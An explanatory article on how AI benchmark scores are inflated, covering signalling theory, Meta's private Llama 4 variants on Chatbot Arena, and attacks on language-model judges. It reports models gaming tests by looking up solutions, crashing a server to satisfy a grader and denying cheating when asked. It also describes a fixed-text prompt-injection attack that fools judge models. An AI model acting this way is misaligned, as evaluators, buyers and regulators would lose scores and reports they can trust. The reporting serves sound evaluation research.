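# Purchased and gamed AI evaluation scores, and when measured capability can be trusted

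## What an evaluation score is evidence of, and how that evidence can be imitated

An AI evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. The tasks may be school mathematics problems, faults in real software that the model has to repair, or everyday requests for which people pick the better of two answers. The developer, the company or group that trains the model, wants a good score. The evaluator, whoever builds, runs or grades the test, wants a score that reflects the model's ability. These aims coincide as long as the only way to get a better score is to build a better model, but often there is an easier way. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the team behind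 Meta's Llama 4 used different models for different benchmarks.

Many decisions depend on these scores. Engineers use them to choose models, and investors use them to defend a company's valuation, as the trade publication R&D World has noted. Branford and Kraft add that operators and regulators use them to judge whether a system is ready for use, and journalists use them to report on AI progress. They read the European Union's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to be benchmarked for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity before they go on the market. Safety teams test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A model's rank on public leaderboards also correlates with how widely customers adopt it, according to earlier research cited in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026).

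### The score as a proxy

Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so a benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which also cannot be measured directly.

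A benchmark score is often weak evidence of ability even when nobody has gamed it. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers. In their review of 445 benchmarks, only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

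Goodhart's law is popularly paraphrased as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) traces the law to Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, with monetary policy in mind, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for purposes of control. The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes, which is most of what matters to a buyer or a regulator. That amount can be calculated with a little arithmetic.

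### What a pass is worth

Suppose 30% of models have some ability. On a test for it, 90% of those models pass, as do 10% of the rest, by luck or by some quirk of the questions. Out of 1,000 models, 270 of the 300 with the ability pass, and so do 70 of the 700 without it. A buyer who sees a pass is therefore looking at one of 340 models, 270 of which have the ability, so the pass raises the probability of ability from 30% to 79%. Bayes' rule gives the same result: 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

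Now let developers find a way to get weak models through. Nothing changes for the able ones.

| Pass rate of models without the ability | Able models that pass | Other models that pass | Probability that a passing model is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 60% | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| 90% | 270 | 630 | 30% |

In the last row the buyer is back at 30%, the same as before the test. How much a pass raises the buyer's estimate depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 9 in the first row, 1.5 in the second and 1 in the third. The difficulty of the questions matters only through those rates, so a very hard test that weak models can pass without the ability it is meant to measure is weaker evidence than an easy one they can't pass.

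Able models may game the test too, but this makes little difference. If gaming raises their pass rate from 90% to 100% while the others pass 60% of the time, the probability that a passing model has the ability rises only from 39% to 42%. Failing is also still informative. In the second row, only 30 of the 310 models that fail have the ability, or about 10%. A buyer can therefore keep using a moderately gamed test to rule models out long after a pass has become weak evidence of ability.

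A buyer who knows the rate of gaming correctly takes a pass to mean a 39% chance that the model is capable, but learns less from the test than before. A buyer who doesn't know about the gaming still assumes 79% and is badly overconfident. When buyers do know, developers of capable models also lose, because an honest pass earns them less credit than it used to.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set out a similar idea for scores on a continuous scale. They treat a model's score as the sum of its true quality, a systematic bias, and random noise that grows as the benchmark's validity falls. The bias includes contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data) and deliberate optimisation for the benchmark. An evaluator can reduce the noise by adding questions or repeating runs, but neither reduces the bias. Esposito and Zhang also model how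 well a single question separates the strongest models. It does so best when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can manage, and its power to separate them falls to zero as it becomes fully predictable to developers or models.

### Signals that cost the able less

Economists' general account of when a visible act is good evidence of a hidden quality starts with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can see how much education an applicant has, but not how productive they are. Spence's "critical assumption" is that education costs productive people less, counting time and strain as well as money. Otherwise everyone facing the same wage offer would choose the same amount of education, and the employer could not tell them apart.

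Spence works this through with two groups. Members of the first produce 1 unit for the employer and members of the second produce 2. A quantity y of education costs the first group y and the second group y/2, and in this example it adds nothing to what anyone produces. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is 1.5, a less productive applicant would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying, which is less than the wage of 1 without it, and so doesn't study. A more productive applicant nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1, and so does. The employer's belief that educated applicants are the productive ones is then correct, and the same holds for any threshold between 1 and 2.

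The arrangement collapses if a diploma mill lowers the first group's cost of reaching the threshold to y/2, the same as the second group's. With that one change, both groups net 1.25 by qualifying, so everyone qualifies and the diploma carries no information. This is the same result as the bottom row of the table above, derived here from incentives.

A benchmark score works as a signal in the same way. A developer with a capable model can get a high score just by running the test. A developer with a weak model has to build a better one, which is slow and expensive, unless it can get the score without the capability, as a student can get a degree from a diploma mill. The score is informative to the extent that it is harder to get with a weak model than with a capable one. Spence adds that a trait can be a signal for some kinds of job and not for others, because the difficulty of acquiring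 it may depend on one ability and not another. Similarly, a good score on leaked questions might still be fair evidence of a good memory.

### Senders who differ in how much they game

Applicants in Spence's example differ only in productivity, but developers also differ in how well they can game tests and how willing they are to do it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this situation. Each agent has a "natural action", what the agent would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and a "gaming ability", how easily the agent can push the action higher. An observer sees only the result and cannot separate the two. As the stakes rise, or as the action becomes easier to manipulate, the observer learns more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. In the slides for a talk on their follow-up paper, Frankel and Kartik (2020) count skill at manipulation,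 private gain from a better result and willingness to cheat as parts of gaming ability, so a developer unwilling to cheat and one who lacks the skill can both count as having low gaming ability.

In the follow-up paper, Frankel and Kartik give a version simple enough to compute, in which the observed result is x = η + mβγ. Here η is the natural action, which for a benchmark is the score the model would get if nobody cared about the score. The term γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the test is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the observer's decision depends on the result. Suppose η and γ are independent and vary equally across developers. Natural differences then account for 80% of the variation in scores when mβ is 0.5, 50% when it is 1, and 20% when it is 2. This share falls as high scores become more rewarding or easier to get by gaming, even if the models stay the same.

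What does the damage is the variation in γ. If every developer had the same gaming ability, every score would rise by the same amount and the order would survive. Take three models whose ungamed scores would be 70, 60 and 50, and share out 45 points of gaming in two different ways:

| Model | Score without gaming | Every model gains 15 | Gains of 0, 15 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85 | 70 |
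| B | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 80 |

Equal gaming keeps the models in the order A, B, C, while unequal gaming with the same total reverses it. But even equal gaming misleads anyone who needs more than a ranking. A regulator with a cut-off of 75 would have passed none of these models on their ungamed scores, and would now pass two. Large enough equal gains would also erase the ranking, because scores are capped at 100. If every model gained 50 points, all three would reach that cap.

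Gaming probably benefits some developers and models more than others. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that teams with ample resources can game the system while more cautious researchers underreport their results. The US standards agency NIST says that loopholes in a test similarly penalise models that keep closer to the intent of their instructions. However, when researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the developer Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating, the more capable models generally cheated more, by NIST's account. If that held everywhere, gaming would widen the gaps between models without changing their order. But the finding only covers what models do during a test, and there is no obvious reason to expect developers with better models to be more willing to select results or buy practice.

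Frankel and Kartik's original paper also shows that revealing an action to more observers can leave the existing ones less well informed. A test that engineers find useful in private can lose its value to them once investors start following it, because developers have more reason to push the score. An observer may also do better by committing in advance to give the score less weight than it seems to deserve. In Frankel and Kartik's numerical illustration, an observer who keeps re-estimating the link between result and quality settles on a weight of 0.7, but 0.6 would work better. The lower weight makes gaming less worthwhile, and the observer gains more from the improved data than they lose by underusing it.

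Computer scientists already do something like this. Participants in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted leaderboards but still used them as "weak priors", rough filters for deciding which models to look at. But they do this privately, and the theoretical benefit depends on developers expecting the discount and responding to it. In a competitive market, a buyer who underuses the score alone gives an advantage to rivals who don't.

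### The cheap routes

There are at least seven ways to raise a score without a matching rise in ability:

- A developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best, which creates a selection effect, a rise in the reported score that comes from the choosing.
- A developer can train on the test's own questions, either on purpose or because they were somewhere in the web pages it collected.
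- A developer can buy or make practice material of the same kind as the test while leaving the test's own questions alone, which is training on the test task.
- Where people or another model judge the answers, a developer can fit the style of the answers to the judge's taste without improving their substance.
- A model can find a task's known solution during the test, on the web or in the test environment, instead of working it out; this is answer lookup.
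- A model can satisfy the scoring rule without doing the task the rule was meant to check, which is grader gaming.
- A developer can pay for the test itself, and the money may bring early sight of the questions or some influence over them.

A model can also inflate its score through its conduct during the test, either by looking up the solution or by exploiting the grader. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes examples of both from the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In some hacking exercises, models searched the internet for published walkthroughs. In others, the model was supposed to break into a server through a particular flaw but instead flooded it with traffic until it crashed, which the automatic grader accepted as success.

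### Deliberate conduct and learned behaviour

Perhaps nobody at the developer wanted that server to crash. People decide to publish the best of several versions, buy practice material or pay for a test, but answer lookup and grader gaming can arise without any such decision, as a by-product of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for results that score well. If a shortcut earns the reward, training makes the model more likely to use it. The outcome is reward hacking, the habit, often learned in training, of maximising the measured score instead of doing the intended task.

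*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the coding-model developer Poolside, describes how the company's own agent, a model that can use software tools over many steps, searched the stored history of a software project and found the reference solution there. Poolside removed the history, then found more of the same kind of behaviour, some of which no repair to the benchmark could have stopped. It found similar behaviour in other companies' models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit to it when asked. Attempts can fail, so this finding does not show how far any published score is inflated, but it does make it hard to treat the behaviour as one developer's lapse.

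A pass counts the same toward a score whatever the motive behind it. Hamin and Edelman therefore define evaluation cheating by its effect, as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. NIST is explicit that the evaluator's intent is what counts, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. Motive does matter for assigning blame and for predicting what will happen next. A selection effect changes only the published scores, whereas a learned habit of taking shortcuts may well appear in a customer's own work. The line between intended and unintended inflation of a score can also blur. If a developer did not teach its model to look up answers but saw it doing so in the transcripts, publishing the score anyway was a deliberate choice.

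Spending is an even poorer guide to motive, because money also buys real ability. Esposito and Zhang attribute the general improvement of models to growth in computing power and training data, both of which are expensive. Wohnig and colleagues mention reports of companies spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get top scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. A model that solves more puzzles with more computation still solves them, even if few customers could afford to run it that way. The economic models are of limited help here, because Frankel and Kartik assume that all manipulation is pure gaming with no useful by-product, but training material often has one. Suppose a developer pays programmers to write ten thousand worked repairs of faulty software. Its model may learn to repair software, or it may learn what the benchmark's questions tend to look like.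 The developer pays the same amount in both cases, so someone has to test the model on repairs that look nothing like the purchased ones to find out which happened.

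## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many private versions

Llama 4, the family of models that Meta released in April 2025, is the best-documented case of a developer testing many versions of a model and publishing one. Meta tested them on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by the votes of people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The leaderboard started in 2023, grew out of the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

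### How votes become scores

A visitor to the Arena types a request, reads the answers of two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site calls this a battle. Ranking models by the share of battles they win would favour any model that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams and players of online games. It gives each model i a strength π_i, and the probability that model i beats model j is

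P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The Arena's software estimates the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. It then converts them to scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model's strength is proportional to 10^(score/400). Only the difference between two models' scores affects their predicted win rates. If model A has 1300 points and model B has 1200, A should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 64% of their battles. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning 53%.

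It takes many votes to tell a 53% win rate from 50%. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The standard error is therefore about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena requires to list a model, and 3.5 points after 10,000. The gap between first and second place can be smaller than that. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two votes out of 57,477 changed the leader.

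### Two Mavericks

Meta released two Llama 4 models over a weekend, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Maverick immediately ranked second on the Arena with 1417 points, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Meta put the score in its press release. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then found in the fine print of Meta's documentation that the Arena had tested an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality". The public could download a different version.

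The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In these battles, the model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with a lot of emoticons. The Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also tested the version that Meta had released. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd on 12 April and warned that score differences between models were often marginal.

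Meta did not deny entering a special version. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". The Verge noted that the practice wasn't explicitly against LMArena's rules. There was also a rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions of other benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to early faults in how various services were running the models.

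Yann LeCun made his remark about different models for different benchmarks in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the team did this "to give better results", that the "results were fudged a little bit", and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* points out that LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been passing on what colleagues told him. His statement is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, because a team can enter a different model in each test without training any of them on the test questions.

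Meta entered one model in the Arena and released a different one. Willison told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that had received it. Meta had also tested many models on the Arena before choosing one, which was less visible than the substitution.

### Twenty-seven private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), published at the end of April 2025, is an audit of the Arena covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles came from data the Arena had already made public. To find models that were still secret, the team collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves.

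*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found no private variants from academic laboratories. The abstract of its conference version describes one unnamed provider that tested 27 variants before making public one model, which ranked second. The count depends on identifying who made each variant, and a model can be wrong about who made it. The Arena's published reply disputes several of the paper's other figures but not this count.

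The corresponding authors work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and some of the team had submitted models to it themselves. The paper discloses this and explains that the study began when Cohere's Aya Expanse seemed to be getting fewer battles than its commercial rivals. Their co-authors come from Princeton, Stanford, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. The Arena also has a financial interest, since it now sells evaluations to AI laboratories, as LMArena (2026) announced. Much of the dispute is about arithmetic that readers can check without trusting either side.

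Singh and colleagues wrote that Arena had an "unstated policy" of letting a few favoured developers test many variants in private. Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked if there was capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they build more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted four Cohere models on the main leaderboard and say they submitted them as an experiment. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants. Arena had therefore disclosed that it tested models privately, but a small laboratory might easily not have known that it could test a whole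 batch and keep the best.

Private testing was certainly routine by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* boasts of more than 300 pre-release tests alongside some 400 public models.

### What luck adds

In its first public response to the paper, the Arena said it only publishes the score of the model a developer releases, so developers can't simply report their highest score from testing. Willison thought this skipped the interesting point, which is that a developer can get the same benefit within this rule by releasing whichever variant scored highest.

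Singh and colleagues used their own models to test how large that benefit could be. In March 2025 they entered Aya-Vision-8B twice under different labels, without telling the Arena that the two entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

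The Arena correctly objected that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the gap was ordinary statistical noise. The published margins are about 21 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then score 17 or more points apart about a quarter of the time. But this does not defend the leaderboard, because a developer who chooses the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. Noise is as likely to lower a single entry's score as to raise it, but discarding the low scores biases the published result upward.

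To estimate the size of the bias, suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will appear about 20 points better than it is.

In practice the variants will differ somewhat. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points, and the winner appears about 28 points above the average variant. Half of the variance in observed scores is real and half is error, so on average half of the winner's lead, about 14 points, would remain if the Arena scored the model again on fresh votes.

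| Variants tested | Apparent gain if all are equally good | Apparent gain if true scores also vary by 10 | Part of that gain that survives fresh votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 22 | 11 |
| 27 | 20 | 28 | 14 |
| 50 | 22 | 32 | 16 |

Going from 2 private variants to 10 raises the best score more than going from 10 to 50, so a developer can benefit from the method without Meta's resources, as long as it has permission to use it.

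These numbers are large enough to reverse a ranking. If a rival's typical model were 15 points better than this developer's typical variant, but the rival submitted only one, the developer with 27 varied attempts would still appear 13 points ahead on average when the scores came out. After enough new votes, it would be about a point behind. Singh and colleagues show the same reversal in a simulation of two model families, where the weaker family scores higher because only its developer can choose among variants.

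But 20 or 30 points would not move a model from 32nd place to second if the main leaderboard is even roughly as crowded as the one in the Aya-Vision experiment, where 38 points spanned nine models. Most of Maverick's fall must have come from a real difference between the experimental version and the released one.

### A hundred points or eleven

Singh and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate the gain, but the second version of their paper reports the result inconsistently. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. One simulation can't have produced both, because the expected maximum rises with the number of variants tested. The abstract of the conference version gives neither figure.

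The authors probably changed the simulation and left the old number in the summary. The Arena criticized the original version, which it described as a set of random draws around a mean of 1200 with an "arbitrarily chosen" variance. The second version describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley-Terry model. In both versions, the result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. Gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points in the observed scores, while gaining 50 points from 20 variants requires about 27.

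The Arena's own estimate is much lower, at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, calls the real effect "an order of magnitude less than claimed". The formula above gives a fairly similar result, about 14 points for 50 equally good models with 3,000 votes each. But according to the note, the Arena simulated *identical* submissions, so its figure estimates only the effect of luck. Developers usually enter variants with different training, in the hope that some will do better.

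The main disagreement is thus over how much real variants differ, and there is very little public evidence on this. The two Aya-Vision-32B variants differed by 38 points, which would be typical if scores had a standard deviation of about 34. But one pair is far too little to estimate the spread, especially a pair presented as the extremes of the results obtained. If observed scores had a standard deviation of 27 points, as the 50-point simulation implies, the best of 27 variants would appear about 54 points above the average. With a measurement error of 10 points, about 47 of those points would remain in a new round of voting. For a given measurement error, then, luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain when the gain is larger. Critics who argue that private testing adds 50 points therefore have to accept that the winning model would keep most of them when tested again.

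The scores of one model's variants may also be more correlated than these calculations assume. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) uses Meta's 27 variants as an example to work out how strict a statistical test should be when such scores rise and fall together. Under its assumptions, 27 correlated variants require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones. Using those numbers in the calculation for equally good variants would reduce the 20 points of luck to between 12 and 18, which is still more than the margin between many neighbouring models.

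### What fresh votes leave behind

The Arena argues that the bias matters little in any case, because it "quickly goes to zero" as new users vote. This is true of the part due to luck, but how quickly it shrinks depends on whether the old votes still count. Under the rules in early 2025, the Arena published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes the developer used to choose the model also counted towards its published score. Suppose luck has added 20 points to a model's score after 1,200 votes. After 2,000 more votes, the expected bias is 20 × 1,200 / 3,200 = 7.5 points. If the Arena counted only the new votes, the expected bias would be zero from the start.

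A bias may mislead people before it fades. Meta quoted Maverick's 1417 points in its launch announcement, and press releases aren't usually updated when scores change. First place can also change hands within days. Singh and colleagues point out that a Gemini model took the lead on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on 20 November and another Gemini on 21 November. They think one developer is unlikely to top the board twice in a week without testing several variants at the same time.

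The Arena sees the part of the gain that doesn't fade as a benefit of private testing, because it helps developers find their best models. "Any non-trivial boost", it wrote in its reply, "has to come from substantial model improvements." According to The Decoder, it also said that if testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable position for someone who wants a pleasant general-purpose chatbot. Products get better when developers measure candidates and choose among them, and Singh and colleagues themselves accept that there are valid reasons for private testing.

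However, the surviving points only show that Arena voters would prefer the chosen variant again. Suppose two of the 27 variants are equally good at mathematics, programming and following instructions, but one writes in a style voters like. It will win the private test and keep winning as long as voters keep that taste. More votes can't reveal this, because the new voters are the same kind of people answering the same question. The experimental Maverick is an extreme case. When the Arena applied its "style control", which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. It was still well above 32nd, so either the adjustments missed much of what voters liked or the experimental version really was better at the conversations they had with it.

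An engineer choosing a model for some other purpose therefore needs to discount the score for both luck and the difference between the Arena's voters and the engineer's own users. The effect of luck fades with time, but accounting for the difference in users requires a different test.

### Practice on the Arena's own prompts

Private variants also give their developer data, because a developer that serves a model from its own computers can keep every prompt visitors send to it. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

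The Arena disputed the paper's account of who gets the data. Its own figure for open models was 40.9%, compared with the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The disagreement seems to be mostly about definitions. The second version of the paper lists 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose training data and code may be secret. The two add up to 38.6%.

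To measure how much such data helps, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples, with 0%, 30% or 70% taken from Arena battles and the total amount of training kept the same. GPT-4o then judged each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% version won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%. The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%.

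The Arena replied that ArenaHard is a different test from the Arena. ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, without human votes, so the 112% can't be read as a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose it because its results have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human rankings. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts. The Arena's argument is stronger on this point, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on one month's prompts helps with similar questions.

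It is harder to say whether the practice taught the model anything useful elsewhere. The three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the authors conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. But few people would expect some extra chat examples to teach a model more facts about law or chemistry. Having people judge the three versions on requests from another chat service would have been a fairer check.

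### The rules in late 2026

The Arena has changed its rules several times since then, and has dealt more firmly with substitution than with selection. Under its current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer can have a score published at launch, shortly before general release, only if it confirms in writing that the model on the Arena is identical to the one it will release. It must also make the model generally available within two weeks and give the Arena access for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, the Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the right one. Meta could not repeat the Maverick episode under these rules without making a false written statement. An April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, already contained the same requirement.

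The Arena still lets developers test several variants privately, "subject to our system's constraints". It gives each variant an anonymous label, reports the result privately to the developer and then removes the variant. The developer can withdraw a variant at any point, and only tests of models that are already public must continue until the results are published. The explicit permission to test several variants dates from a policy that LMArena (2025) issued that September. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit of perhaps three variants at a time and a ban on withdrawing any score. The current policy contains neither, and it doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried.

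Instead, since 18 September 2025, the Arena has labelled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until "enough fresh votes" have come in after release. In its April 2025 reply, it had proposed a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes for cases where a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The current policy doesn't specify a number of votes, but the label applies however few variants the developer tested.

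The label doesn't by itself remove the votes the developer used to choose a version, though Arena can remove them. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, about three weeks after the model first appeared on most of them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives no reason, so the recalculation shouldn't be treated as a correction for selection, but it does show that scoring a model on fresh votes alone is technically simple.

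Other complaints in *The Leaderboard Illusion* were followed by more change, though the paper may not have caused it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of the 243 public models had quietly stopped receiving battles, although the Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. The Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models. In September 2025 a model's chance of appearing in a battle still rose with its score, which gave the leading developers more data. The current policy makes that chance "typically uniform", with some adjustments. The Arena still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve.

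Statisticians have proposed corrections that a leaderboard could apply by itself. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top model on any noisy leaderboard has probably been lucky, even if every developer submits only once. They estimate how much luck inflated its score by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and seeing how the ranking changes, and they recommend reporting a range of plausible ranks for each model. But their method assumes a fixed pool of models, so it can't account for variants that a developer tested and withdrew before anyone else saw them.

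The Arena has also become quite good at correcting observable biases. In May 2026 it noticed that voters favoured the answer on the left in one new type of battle, and it added a term to the Bradley-Terry calculation to cancel the effect. It could not correct for developers publishing only their best variant using public scores alone, because the adjustment depends on how many variants the developer tried and how similar they were. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* estimates the effect of this selection using a grid of hypothetical cases. In 29.7% of them, accounting for the hidden variants changed the conclusion about whether one model was really ahead of another. The Arena has the relevant records because it ran the private tests. In April 2025 Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tested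 and the scores of the unreleased ones.

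## Judges that can be won over without better answers

Collecting enough human votes to rank a new model on Chatbot Arena can take weeks or months, so developers who want a result sooner have a language model compare the answers instead. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) cites figures that make this seem reasonable. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators 69% of the time, slightly more often than a single human did (66%). The paper then describes a program that ignores the question and still scores as well as or better than the best real models.

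### One answer to every question

The program, a "null model", returns the same text for every request. Zheng and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks that use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 requests, and the judge picks between the entrant's answer and one written by GPT-4. Arena-Hard-Auto, the 500-prompt test that Singh and colleagues used, works in much the same way. MT-Bench has 80 requests, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. The same version of GPT-4 judged all three.

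The team first tried persuasion. Null models that always answered "Pick me!" or gave a fixed statement that the answer was accurate and complete won less than 1% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval. The team then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's form, and used automated trial and error to find a prefix that made it work better. They tuned the prefix on other, publicly available requests, so the null model didn't depend on seeing the benchmark's questions.

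| Benchmark | Best verified real model, before October 2024 | Fixed text, written by hand | Fixed text with tuned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 57.5% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 82.6% | 67.2% | 83.0% |
| MT-Bench (mark out of 10) | 8.96 | 7.75 | 9.55 |

The Arena-Hard-Auto result is a tie, because the difference in scores is within the margin of error of one to two points. On AlpacaEval, the null model won by 29 points.

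An answer can mislead the judge because the judge receives the grading instructions, the request and the answers as one continuous text. Labels show where each part begins, but they are also text, and an answer can contain convincing copies of them. The judge may then mistake part of the answer for grading instructions and follow it.

A weaker judge is no safer. When two smaller Llama 3 models did the judging, the handwritten text won less than 3% of comparisons, possibly because those models are worse at following instructions, including fake ones. Adding a tuned prefix raised its win rate to more than 95% with both judges.

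Zheng and colleagues also tested two defences. One was to keep the exact wording of the judge's form secret and publish only paraphrases, but with the smaller Llama model as judge, a text tuned on the paraphrases won 92.1% of comparisons under the real form. The other was to filter out text to which a language model assigns low probability, but the handwritten version passed any filter lenient enough to accept all of GPT-4's ordinary answers.

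Anyone who read the null model's output would have rejected it immediately, so the experiment is not evidence that a real leaderboard entry won this way. The more worrying result is that appending the same text to normal answers from GPT-3.5 raised the win rate above 90%.

### Judges since 2024

The GPT-4 version in the experiment is now obsolete, but more recent research suggests that the weakness persists. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attacks and 7 defences on 12 judge models, including commercial, open and reasoning models. The judges were broadly vulnerable, and simple handmade attacks did surprisingly well. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. Two evaluators using the same judge model may therefore face very different risks, which they can only discover by testing their own prompts.

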